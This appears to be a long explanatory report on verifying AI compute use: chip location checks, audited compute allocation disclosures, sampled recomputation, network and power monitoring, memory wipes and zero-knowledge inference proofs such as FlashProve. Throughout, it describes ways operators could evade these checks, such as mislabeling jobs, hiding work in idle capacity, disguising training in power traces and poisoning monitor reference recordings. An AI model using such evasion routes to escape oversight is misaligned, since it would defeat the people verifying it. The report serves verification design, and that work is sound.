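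Timing can check the location of a single chip, which satellites and power records cannot do, but only to within a region. That is precise enough for export control, which depends on the country a chip is in. It would not tell an inspector whether the chip is in the declared data center or in an undeclared one across town.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software that customers could choose to install to estimate the location of its chips in this way. Honest customers might find it useful for tracking their chips, but smugglers presumably would not install it.

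### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some kind of location check. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, to stop smugglers from taking advanced American chips to China. On December 8, 2026, negotiators released the text of the annual defense bill, which included the act. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) says both chambers still had to hold final votes, and cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was expected to adopt new export controls within days.

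The act might not lead to timing signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version would require a "chip security mechanism" and lists several kinds, including location signals and periodic audits at the buyer's approved site. The Commerce Department would choose, and would have up to a year after the act became law to impose the requirement. Huizenga's June amendment (U.S. House, 2026) begins with a government assessment of which mechanisms could work.

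Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects to the word "periodic". If buyers know when auditors are coming, they can move things before the visit, which is why nuclear inspectors give short notice. This is a good objection to the wording, though the department could still choose to make random visits.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's staff, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it.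 Still, the physics of a timing check is simple, and a rough check by country requires much less of a chip than most of the methods in later sections.

Another objection is that a compulsory location feature gives hackers something new to attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues this and warns that the feature could weaken the systems of allied countries that rely on American chips. The risk to the chip depends on which mechanism the department picks, because a feature that responds to outside signals adds some risk and an in-person audit adds none.

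Even a well-run version would cover only part of a world registry. The March text applies to chips exported to a foreign country or moved within one, so it leaves out American data centers. It also doesn't cover chips that China makes for itself. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that export controls already make computing power contested. Chinese officials would have some reason to see American location checks as a way to enforce those controls rather than the start of a mutual inventory.

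### Recording what the chips did

Once a verifier knows which chips a company has, it needs to know what those chips were used for. The most detailed public plan is the AI Futures Project's "verified compute allocation disclosures". A company would regularly report how it divides its computing between research, customers and other uses, and an outside auditor would check the report. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, made the case for the plan on November 10, and Dean and Larsen published the procedure a week later. They wrote it quickly and say they are not very confident in any one detail.

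The company starts by logging every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and the time window. For research, the log also records the person responsible, the code and the datasets. For customer work, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the conversation will later be used for training. For a monitor that looks for misuse, it records which job is being monitored.

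The log also has to show which jobs started other jobs, because AI agents now do much of the work inside these companies. An employee's question to a coding agent may use very little computing, but the agent might respond by launching an experiment on a thousand chips. Under the plan, the experiment's entry identifies the agent that started it, and the agent's entry points to the experiment.

Next, the company converts everything into H100-equivalent hours. Dean and Larsen's sample log includes Nvidia's H100 and GB200, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium2, and a wrong conversion rate between chips can distort the share of computing reported as research. For example, a company might have 10,000 old chips and 10,000 new ones, and the agreed rate might count a new chip as two old ones when it is really as good as three for research. If the company does all its research on 2,250 of the new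 chips, it will report 15% of its computing as research, but the true share is about 17%. Lifland and colleagues see a similar weakness in SB 27, under which companies with a wider mix of chips have more room to choose an assignment that makes them look better.

AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, using the broad definition of capabilities research described earlier. After that, the company estimates how much of its computing capacity was idle. Chips are idle if they are spares, down for repair, or in new racks that nobody has started to use.

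If an auditor accepts a company's figure for idle time without checking it, the company could hide a large job in that time. Idle time is 7% in Dean and Larsen's example. In a company with 100,000 H100s, that is equivalent to 7,000 chips, which could perform 10^25 operations in about six weeks of full-time work.

The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. The report gives the allocation, the method, the conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, along with descriptions of some randomly chosen projects. Dean and Larsen want the company to publish it somewhere that lying carries legal risk. They would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires and move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation as soon as possible. They expect the risk to make a chief executive and a board check their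 own company more carefully, to avoid signing a false statement by accident.

Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. Lifland would ideally like governments to support the auditors.

### What a 6% error does to a 15% cap

Dean and Larsen illustrate the plan with a company that moves most of its research computing to other uses:

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
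| Customer work that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Detecting misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capabilities share, which is the sum of the first two rows, falls from 66% to 20%. If the company has 100,000 H100s, it moves the equivalent of 46,000 out of capabilities work, with 32,000 going to customers and 7,000 each to misuse detection and other research. The company keeps all its chips running and can sell more computing than before. This should make the plan easier for a company to accept than a shutdown, though its research would suffer.

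Dean and Larsen consider a stricter cap of 15% from January 2027, meant to seriously slow AI down. They roughly estimate that it would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. A company under such a cap would have a strong motive to cheat, and they argue that basic logging and auditing would not be robust enough. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under significant pressure.

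The effect of the 6% on the cap depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reports using 15% for research might really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. If it is 6% of the reported research figure, the true share is at most about 16%, which is little cause for concern. Hidden or mislabeled work could come from any part of the company's computing, so a cautious regulator should plan for 21%.

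Even then, the cap would slow software progress considerably. By Tadepalli's rough formula, a cut from 66% to 15% slows progress to 51% of its former pace. If cheating limits the cut to 21%, progress still slows to 60%.

Lower caps require more accurate auditing. The AI Futures Project's proposals in August left at most 5% for everything except outside customers and safety research. With a possible error of six percentage points, a company that reported 5% might be using 11%, more than twice its allowance.

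### Why other limits need the same accounts

Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI down, apart from extreme ones such as switching the chips off, depends on accounts like these. Even a plan that only requires certain safeguards needs a penalty for companies that lack them, and the usual penalty is to stop them from training, which somebody then has to check.

As Lifland points out, a company can get around almost any rule by deceiving auditors about the computing they can see or by doing the forbidden work on chips they are not monitoring.

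Even a waiting period for new models, which sets dates rather than percentages, requires this kind of accounting. To enforce it, an auditor has to know that no internal job is using a restricted model, that jobs labeled as customer work really are for customers, and that no chips are missing from the account. The choice between a waiting period and a cap on research computing has been controversial. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has argued for blocking internal use of new models rather than moving computing away from research. The post rates the cap as about equal or slightly better and favors combining the two. On Lifland's argument, the auditor needs much the same records for either.

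Lifland also thinks that rules should slow research as well as training. If companies must delay training runs but can keep improving their algorithms, the improvements accumulate. Progress may then come in a sudden burst when the runs go ahead, and a rival may steal the unused ideas in the meantime. To prevent this, a regulator has to know how much computing goes into research, which a record of large training runs would not show.

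The argument is convincing that the accounting must cover every chip, since any limit that leaves chips running can fail if some go unwatched. It is less convincing as a case for the whole package. A ban on training runs above a fixed size requires an auditor to tell large training jobs from other work, but not to decide whether a research project serves safety or capabilities. Lifland also concedes that publishing the figures is not strictly necessary, as long as someone independent has checked them.

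*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that overall figures, such as the total FLOP behind a model or the split between training and running models, are probably not enough. A company could accurately report that 15% of its compute went to training, yet have used all of that 15% on the one training run others feared. The log behind the percentages matters more, because an auditor can use it to ask about a particular job.

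### Where the accounts can go wrong

The auditor sees a log written by software that the company controls. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives could lie, and that some employees could conspire without the executives' knowledge. An auditor with a reliable count of the chips can notice if the log leaves out some of their hours. But if someone logs a secret job under an innocent label, the total will still be correct. To catch that, the auditor has to repeat some of the work, measure the machines, or have the chips sign their own records.

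Once a company has a research allowance, every team has a reason to describe its work as something other than research, and many of those descriptions will be partly true. Dean and Larsen expect misclassification to happen even without explicit deception. They propose that companies state explicitly in their reports that they are not mislabeling capabilities work or doing it on outside computing, so that anyone doing either would be making a false statement and not just a generous judgment.

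Another difficulty is that some customers have "zero data retention" contracts, under which the AI company does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. For these customers, the log would record the account, the model and the number of tokens but no transcript. The auditor could see how much computing the customer used but not whether it was for tax advice or AI research. This matters more after the reallocation, because customers then account for 51% of the computing. If a fifth of that came under such contracts, about 10% of the company's computing would have no transcript, an amount equal to half the capabilities allowance. Forcing the company to keep the data would fill the gap, but hospitals, banks and law firms ask for these contracts because they do not want anyone to keep it.

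A company can also do research with computing that is not in its own accounts, by renting chips or relying on another company's research. The startup loophole in SB 27 is one example. The broader scheme of Baker and colleagues comes closer to addressing this problem. Both cloud providers and the AI companies that rent from them would have to declare their computing, so each large rental should appear in two sets of records. This works only if the provider's country has joined the agreement, and Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI chips concentrated in countries that cooperate.

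## Checking declared work by repeating samples and measuring the machines

An auditor who doubts an entry in a company's log can check it by recomputation, which means doing the job again and seeing whether the result matches. If the entry records a certain model's answer to a question, the auditor loads the same weights onto a trusted machine, asks the same question and compares the answers. Repeating everything would take a second data center, so practical schemes repeat only a random sample. The auditor can also measure the machines' network traffic, memory and electricity use, and look for signs of activity beyond the declared work.

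### How a verifier repeats a sample

The operator first gives the verifier a hash of the model's weights and of the program that runs them. While the data center works, the operator logs the input, output and settings of every job, and every hour or so it sends the verifier a hash of the new entries. The verifier chooses which entries to test only after it receives this hash, because an operator that knew the choice in advance could log those entries honestly and make up the rest.

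The operator then sends the full data for the chosen entries to a secure room, where trusted machines check it against the hashes, repeat the jobs and compare the results. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of MIRI proposes keeping these machines off every outside network. Cankaya also proposes wiping memory and accounting for the site's resources, in case recomputation alone misses something.

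The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* applies here too. If 1% of the entries are false, 300 tests have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, however long the log is. But in a log of 100 million answers, 1% is a million false entries. A small sample limits only the share of false entries, and whether those that could remain matter depends on how much work an operator can hide in each one.

Agreeing on who builds the trusted machines is harder. If the rival government builds them, it can be sure which program they run, but the developer will worry that they leak its secrets. If the developer builds them, the government has to trust their results without proof. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from a verification startup, treats this as the most critical difficulty of recomputation, because both sides have to trust the same room, which handles model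 weights and customers' data.

Physical isolation protects large secrets better than small ones. Suppose the room's walls and filters limit any leak to a thousand bits a second. Leaking a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 250 years, while leaking a ten-page description of a new training method would take a few minutes.

### From proof-of-learning to current prototypes

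Recomputation of training goes back to proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The trainer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records which data it trained on in between. A checker can then load one saved version, repeat the steps to the next and compare the result with the saved weights, without repeating the whole run. Jia and colleagues had ownership disputes largely in mind, since a thief who copied the finished weights would have no such record. But researchers soon found ways to fake one. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking training, cites a 2022 attack and a 2023 paper, *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think*, which all seven of the original authors also signed.

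*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) turned the idea into a plan for governments. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would collect these fingerprints from a sample of chips. The developer would have to account for them with a record of the training run, and inspectors could repeat parts of that run. Governments would also track the supply of chips, so that nobody could train on chips the inspectors never saw. Many later designs keep this outline but move the recording to devices outside the chip, which technicians could add to existing data centers.

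Some recent work repeats parts of training for a customer instead of a government. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides fine-tuning and inference into blocks. The company doing the work records hashes of the state at the edges of each block, and the customer repeats chosen blocks inside a trusted execution environment. Each block depends only on the state at its edges, so the customer can check many blocks at once. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) concerns training that protects the privacy of people in the data. An ordinary GPU does most of the work, while a trusted execution environment keeps the official copy of the model and repeats a sample of the steps. Training stops if a result is too far off. Otherwise, the environment releases the model with a certificate when the run finishes.

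Amodo is building a pilot system for checks between rivals. It uses a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, network taps, and a method called DiFR to compare results. Lucid is running a testbed of H100 servers where, according to Amodo, a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. Given what happened to proof-of-learning, schemes that have not faced such a team deserve little confidence.

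### Why honest machines disagree

Two machines can both run the declared work and still give slightly different results, because computers round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A large model adds up thousands of products to compute a single value, and a chip splits each sum among many units that work at once. A different type of chip, a new version of the software, or even a change in how many customers the chip is serving can change the order of addition.

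These tiny differences can grow. A model writes one token at a time by giving every candidate a score. If two candidates have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one ranks higher. From that token onward the two answers may have little in common, so a verifier who compared complete answers would accuse honest operators.

*DiFR* (2025) avoids this by feeding the operator's finished answer back into the model. At each position, the verifier calculates what the model should have written next, given the operator's text up to that point, so one odd token does not spoil the comparison for the rest. Models usually choose among likely tokens with some randomness, but the same seed (the number that starts the random number generator) should give the same choices, so the operator also has to declare the seed.

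The verifier adds up the mismatches over a batch of answers and decides whether they are rounding noise or evidence that the operator departed from the declared specification, for example by running different weights, storing the weights with fewer digits to save money, or changing how the model chooses tokens. Raising the cutoff for acceptable mismatches reduces false accusations but leaves more room to cheat. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on LessWrong, an undeclared model could produce about 1% of a server's output without arousing suspicion under current prototypes.

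In training, small deviations can add up over many steps. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* therefore keeps a running total of the deviations it has accepted as rounding error, and issues the certificate only if that total also stays within a limit.

The alternative is to remove the noise. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that GPUs can give identical results if the operator fixes the type of chip and the versions of the driver and libraries, and avoids sums whose order depends on which unit finishes first. The verifier can then check that every byte is the same, without allowing a tolerance. The slowdown can be small. The AI company Thinking Machines puts it at about 5% in its own training. But the trusted machines have to use the same type of chip as the data center, even if one of the governments distrusts the manufacturer. Lucid Computing also warns that developers might have to redesign their models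 and the software around them to remove other sources of randomness.

### Telling training apart without reading the program

A perfect match shows that the operator described a job accurately, but the job could still be part of a forbidden training run. A trusted machine could repeat a training step exactly, just like any other calculation. A verifier who can read the program might recognize training if the operator hasn't disguised it, but a developer with valuable secrets would rather not show the program.

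*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 paper, proposes separating the two kinds of work by size. The operator first freezes the model's weights and the program that runs them. Anyone with this frozen package should then be able to reproduce any single answer from a small input and a modest amount of computation. A million tokens of text, longer than almost any conversation, take up about 2 megabytes. The verifier can therefore limit each job's input, output and computation without disturbing ordinary customers.

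Large training runs do not fit within such limits. Training on a trillion tokens takes a million times as much text as the million-token conversation, and at least about a million times as much computation. If an operator tried to split the run into steps small enough to pass, each step would need the weights from the previous step and the running records that the training program uses. These are not in the frozen package, so they would count as input. For one of the largest open models, they total 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the 2-megabyte allowance.

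The verifier needs to see only hashes, sizes and amounts of computation, so the developer can keep its weights and program private. The argument assumes that the verifier sees all traffic in and out of the machines, that the machines carry nothing undeclared from one job to the next, and that nobody can train a frontier model in tiny pieces that share very little information. The paper argues that no frontier run could pass, even with training algorithms designed for the purpose. A cheater would have to shrink the inputs to a frontier run about a millionfold to fit within the limits, but a small fine-tuning job comes much closer to fitting.

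### Watching the network and wiping the memory

Recomputation and compartmentalization both need a complete record of what enters and leaves the machines. Taps on the lines between a data center and the outside world can supply part of that record. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that these taps would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data center. The links inside the building carry far more data and are much harder to tap, so Cankaya expects that monitoring them would have to start small and expand in phases.

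A verifier can also limit how fast data moves. In training, machines constantly exchange corrections to the weights, while a machine that only runs a model exchanges questions and answers. According to the LessWrong essay, the cables between racks carry about 400 gigabytes a second. A rack that answers text questions needs only about 20 kilobytes a second, by the essay's estimate from Google's traffic, so a limit of 100 kilobytes a second would leave some slack. Under that limit, one full set of corrections for a model with a trillion parameters would take almost four months to leave the rack, compared with a few seconds at the normal speed.

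The right limit depends on what customers do. Lucid Computing suggests 125 megabytes a second for a rack of 72 chips, more than a thousand times as much, because customers who send many images might use 30 to 60. At that limit, the same corrections take a little over two hours. Lucid's design adds a router that sends each request to a random rack, so that racks cannot easily pass partial results to one another. No single rack would have enough memory to train a model much larger than today's.

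Lucid Computing estimates that a developer who secretly trained a model ten times the size of today's largest under these rules would need at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. The estimate comes from an analysis by Anthropic's Claude, and at publication Lucid had not yet built the system or let anyone attack it. The system doesn't require anyone to repeat work or see weights, but it offers weaker assurance against smaller models and new training methods. Operators would also have to move web searches and other tools out of the racks that run the model. The system looks promising as a way to slow down the next very large model, and Lucid presents it as a first phase before recomputation.

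Memory wipes remove anything an operator has built up inside the machines. The verifier sends a seed, and the machines fill their memory with random-looking data calculated from it. The verifier then asks for the contents of a few random locations, with a short deadline. The data takes time to calculate, so only a machine that has stored it can meet the deadline. Afterwards the operator reloads the approved weights.

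The wipe has to be almost complete, because a small hidden model of 1 gigabyte would take up only 0.005% of the memory in a rack with 19,200 gigabytes (100 chips with 192 gigabytes each). The wipe can also be slow. An initial test on one rack took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes of storage unwiped, most of it spare drive capacity that ordinary software cannot reach. Keeping the drives outside the rack would avoid much of this problem and shorten the wipe.

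### Measuring electricity

Power use is attractive evidence because a verifier can measure it without the operator's help and without seeing any data. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together, exchange results and start again, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a 1% false alarm rate. It needed only two power readings a second.

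They also tried eight ways to hide the training, and only one worked. It concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small tests, an operator using this disguise also needed 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. These results are encouraging, but they come from a simulated building, and a real one is probably less tidy.

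Power is less useful for calculating how much hidden work a site could have done. The energy an operation uses depends on the chip, its software, the cooling, and even the numbers involved. An operator could therefore misstate how demanding its declared work was and use the difference for something else. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers tighten the estimate by having the verifier repeat declared work with the real data on the same type of chip. The verifier then knows to within a few percent how much energy that work should have used. This still leaves a lot of room at a large site, since a 3% error at a site with 100,000 H100s would be equivalent to 3,000 chips.

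### One chip, 23.4 hours of current

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured a single real chip instead of a simulated building. A probe around one of an Nvidia H200's power cables recorded the current about 200,000 times a second, for a total of 23.4 hours over 62 runs. In some runs the chip was idle or did work unrelated to AI, and in others it ran or trained a small language model with 168 million parameters. Some of the training was disguised in one of five ways.

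Earlier detectors learned from labeled examples of training. Kimpson cites two from 2026 that reached 97% and 98% accuracy. In both studies, the detection rate fell below 50% against at least one disguise missing from the examples, though in one it recovered with a further test. The new monitor learned only from recordings of permitted work, in which the chip generated text, read prompts or idled. It scores each five-second stretch of current by how much the stretch differs from this reference. Further recordings of permitted work set the threshold for the scores, and an alarm starts when three out of five consecutive stretches exceed it.

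The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained prohibited training, including disguised training, without having learned from any examples of either. On a separate test day, the declared work contained hidden episodes of training that lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recording captured in full. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the others was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

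The chip was idle for about 8.35 of the 8.8 hours behind that last figure and generated text for less than half an hour. No alarm went off while it was generating text, but that period was so short that the true rate during text generation could be as high as six alarms an hour.

The monitor's accuracy depends on the reference recordings. If they leave out a permitted kind of work, the monitor raises so many false alarms that the problem is obvious. When the reference contained only text generation, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time. A corrupt reference can go unnoticed. If the operator runs training while the verifier is recording, the monitor treats training as normal, so it later misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work. In one test, adding a minute and a half of training to 28 minutes of recordings completely hid the hardest case.

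An honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson trained the monitor without idle time but included idle time when setting the threshold, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

A verifier therefore has to make sure that the operator cannot train during the recordings. The recordings should cover several days, because a reference from a single session flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days. The verifier should also test the monitor with real training. This would have exposed the monitor that missed all 188 episodes, since it flagged only 0.17% of openly run training. But when the recordings used to set the threshold contained training, the monitor still caught more than 99% of open training while missing hidden training, so the test is informative only if the training in it resembles what a cheater would do.

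The experiment does not show that the method would work in a whole data center. It used one chip and one tiny model, and nobody adapted the disguises to fool this monitor. A large operator runs many models under changing loads, and the reference would have to include all of them. If each of 10,000 chips had its own probe and raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. Combining signals from many chips might reduce that number, but Kimpson did not test this. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. An alarm would give an inspector a reason to ask for an explanation, much as an anomaly does under nuclear safeguards.

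### Run-only data centers first, or permitted training too

Most of these checks are easiest in data centers that only run models, because the weights stay the same and the inputs are small. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would therefore verify those data centers first and permitted training later. The political argument is that a pause on training would cost less if companies could keep serving customers. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, points out that the tools are not ready. A treaty today would probably mean shutting data centers down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm it. Better tools would allow the data centers to restart.

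*Notes on software based compute usage verification* also suggests that run-only checks might reduce the political will that a pause requires. It says the checks probably don't need clever cryptography, and a diplomatic arrangement might work instead. The American and Chinese governments could put the chips in a data center in Greenland and have a technician from each country set up each machine together. This would be slow and would require great trust in the building.

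Run-only checks also have to be very good before they slow training much. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model, so a developer with a small secret site for the rest of the work might gain a lot from declared machines that only appear to be serving customers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that a verifier would need at least one of three things:

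- an account of computation or memory that covers more than 95% of what the machines can do
- memory wipes every few minutes
- recomputation accurate enough to leave less than 0.01% of the output open to abuse

The 1% that current prototypes leave open is a hundred times too much for the last of these, and a 24-hour wipe is hundreds of times too slow. The essay's author guesses that any one of the three would delay training by at least a year with today's algorithms, but perhaps not at all if AI systems were rapidly inventing new ones. In a later note, the author wrote that reliable memory checks and recomputation were probably workable and expected prototypes within months. The thresholds come from about a week's research, so the exact numbers matter less than the size of the gap.

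In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (December 1, 2026), Lui cautions against placing all or most technical and political bets on inference-only verification. Checking training, for example by confirming that a run stays below an agreed number of FLOP, would let some training continue. Lui does not call inference-only verification useless or ask researchers to rush into verifying training, which is arguably harder.

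Lui's caution is sound, because the choice of tools affects which agreements are possible. A run-only check can support a pause or a rule that chips may run only approved models, but not a cap on the size of training runs or the monitoring that MIRI's draft treaty requires for the mid-sized runs it permits. It also would not help safety researchers who need to train models. If negotiators have only these checks, they will have to choose between banning all training at the monitored sites and trusting each other's claims about it. Starting with run-only checks still makes sense, provided somebody is also working on checks for training.

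So far, that work has mainly produced methods for a customer to check a supplier, at a much smaller scale than a frontier run. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) observe that rules based on training computation still rely on developers' self-reports, because no technical method exists to verify a training run. They argue that zero-knowledge proofs could make this verification possible, even at frontier scale.

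## Proving a computation without revealing it

Zero-knowledge proofs are much more developed for running a model than for training one. They appeal to rivals because they avoid the shared secure room that recomputation needs. The weights stay with the developer, and the rival government needs only a file and an ordinary computer to check the proof. The drawback is that proving an answer takes far more computing than producing it, roughly 40 to 95 times as much in two systems published in November 2026.

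### From an answer to a proof

The developer first rewrites the model as a calculation with whole numbers. A proof consists of exact equations, and small rounding differences between machines that run the model correctly would make an equation false. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a version in which every weight is a whole number from −127 to 127 and every rounding step has exactly one correct result.

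Next, the developer commits to the weights. Many systems use a Merkle tree for this, because the developer later has to show that small parts of the file are genuine, and a single hash of the whole file can't be used to check a part on its own. The developer cuts the file into pieces, hashes each piece, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains, which serves as the commitment. To show that one piece out of a million belongs to it, the developer supplies the piece and 20 hashes.

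When a question arrives, the developer runs the model, records every intermediate number and commits to those numbers too. Each layer defines equations that the weights and the recorded numbers must satisfy. In a matrix multiplication, for example, every output must equal a sum of inputs multiplied by weights.

Checking each equation would take as long as running the model, so the verifier uses random tests. Suppose a prover claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Redoing the calculation takes 125 billion multiplications of individual numbers. The verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers *r* and check that *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*, which takes 75 million. A wrong *C* passes only if the random numbers cancel the error. If all arithmetic is done modulo a prime *p* and each number in *r* can take *p* values, the chance of this is at most 1 in *p*.

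Modern systems use a more general test called the sumcheck protocol. The prover expresses its claim as one enormous sum. In each round it sends a short polynomial, the verifier replies with a random number, and the remaining sum becomes half as long. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so a prover who lies in one round will almost certainly have to defend another false claim in the next. After *n* rounds only one value is left to check, and the chance that a false claim has slipped through is at most

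*nd* / |F|

where |F| is how many values the random number can take. In Sable that is about 2^124. With 40 rounds and polynomials of degree 3, the chance is less than 1 in 10^35.

The last value depends on the committed data, so the verifier has to look at some of that data. Before hashing the data, the developer stretches it to twice its length with an error-correcting code. The encoded versions of any two different data sets differ in more than half of their places, so checking a few random places is enough to expose a mismatch. Sable opens 153 places in each column.

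The developer can carry out this whole exchange alone by taking each "random" number from a hash of everything it has written so far. It cannot pick a convenient number, because changing any earlier line changes the hash. The result is a file that anyone can check later. Cryptographers call it a SNARK, short for succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, or a zkSNARK if it also hides the private data. Lean's *ArkLib*, a project to verify such systems by computer, lists private payments and credential checks among their uses.

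A good proof system has three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover's proof passes, which protects the developer from false accusations. Soundness means that a prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted, which is what the rival government cares about. Zero knowledge means that the file reveals nothing except that the claim is true. Formally, this holds if somebody without the weights, but with control over the random challenges, could simulate a file that looks just like a real one.

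A proof system can have the other two properties without zero knowledge. Sable lacks it, and each proof opens a little more of the encoded weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. A system with zero knowledge mixes random numbers into the data so that the parts a proof opens reveal nothing about the original data.

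### Why rounding and curves are expensive

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in running a model, but proving it takes relatively little computation. The steps that are harder to prove are the ones that normally take a chip almost no work.

Suppose a prover must show that 1,000 divided by 64, rounded down, is 15. The equation 1,000 = 64 × 15 + 40 is not enough, because 1,000 = 64 × 14 + 104 is also true. To rule out 14, the prover must also show that the remainder lies between 0 and 63, which is hard to express as an ordinary equation. The usual solution is a lookup, in which the prover shows that the remainder appears in an agreed table of permitted values.

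Nonlinear layers need tables as well. Softmax uses exponentials to set how much attention each earlier token gets, and a function called SiLU is applied to other numbers in the model. Neither can be written as a short equation in whole numbers, so the designer calculates the values in advance and the prover shows that every use matches a row of the table. For one text of 16,384 tokens in Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, Solberg counts 7 × 10^11 lookups, or around 43 million per token. The recorded numbers fill several terabytes, so the program processes the model one layer at a time and recalculates what it cannot store.

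Large numbers also cause a problem. Proof systems do arithmetic that starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed prime. Sable's prime is 2,130,706,433, which is small enough to make the arithmetic fast on a GPU. But two sides of an equation can differ by exactly this prime and still appear equal, so the designer has to add checks that keep every number small enough to prevent this.

Using whole numbers also changes the model's answers. Solberg compared the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B with the usual one and found that both ranked the same next token as most likely at 86.3% of positions in a standard set of texts. The effect on usefulness seems to be smaller than this suggests, since whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The proof covers only the whole-number version,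 so a developer who wants to prove that it serves the model that passed the safety tests should run those tests on that version and serve the same one to customers.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, published on November 2, 2026, introduced FlashProve, the first of these systems to handle a model close in size to commercial ones at a practical speed. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The work of proving depends on the number of parameters used per token, so proving Maverick's output takes much less computation than proving that of a model of the same size that uses all its parameters.

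The provider first prepares a commitment to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. One commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The limit exists because the commitment hides the weights; Sable's plain commitment, which hides nothing, has no limit. The client downloads a 6.5 MB file once and then receives an 18.78 MB proof for each 1,024-token request. The client can check a proof without a GPU or the weights, in about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

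Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that a single H100 proves 111 tokens a second for a batch of 24 requests, which takes about 3 minutes and 40 seconds. For one request, the speed falls to 17 tokens a second and the proof takes about a minute. Both times are too long for a customer waiting for an answer, but they hardly matter to an inspector who asks for proofs the next day.

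FlashProve used about 72 times the GPU time that Maverick normally needs, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The comparison used vLLM, a widely used program for running models, on eight H100s. These figures are high, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number.

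Anthropic called the release "intermediate progress", and it still handles only short texts. A request can have at most 1,024 tokens, or fewer than 800 words for the question and answer together. AI agents routinely handle hundreds of times as much text. Proving a computation on a longer text also takes more work per token, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. In Sable's longest test, with 16,384 tokens, attention accounted for about half of the work.
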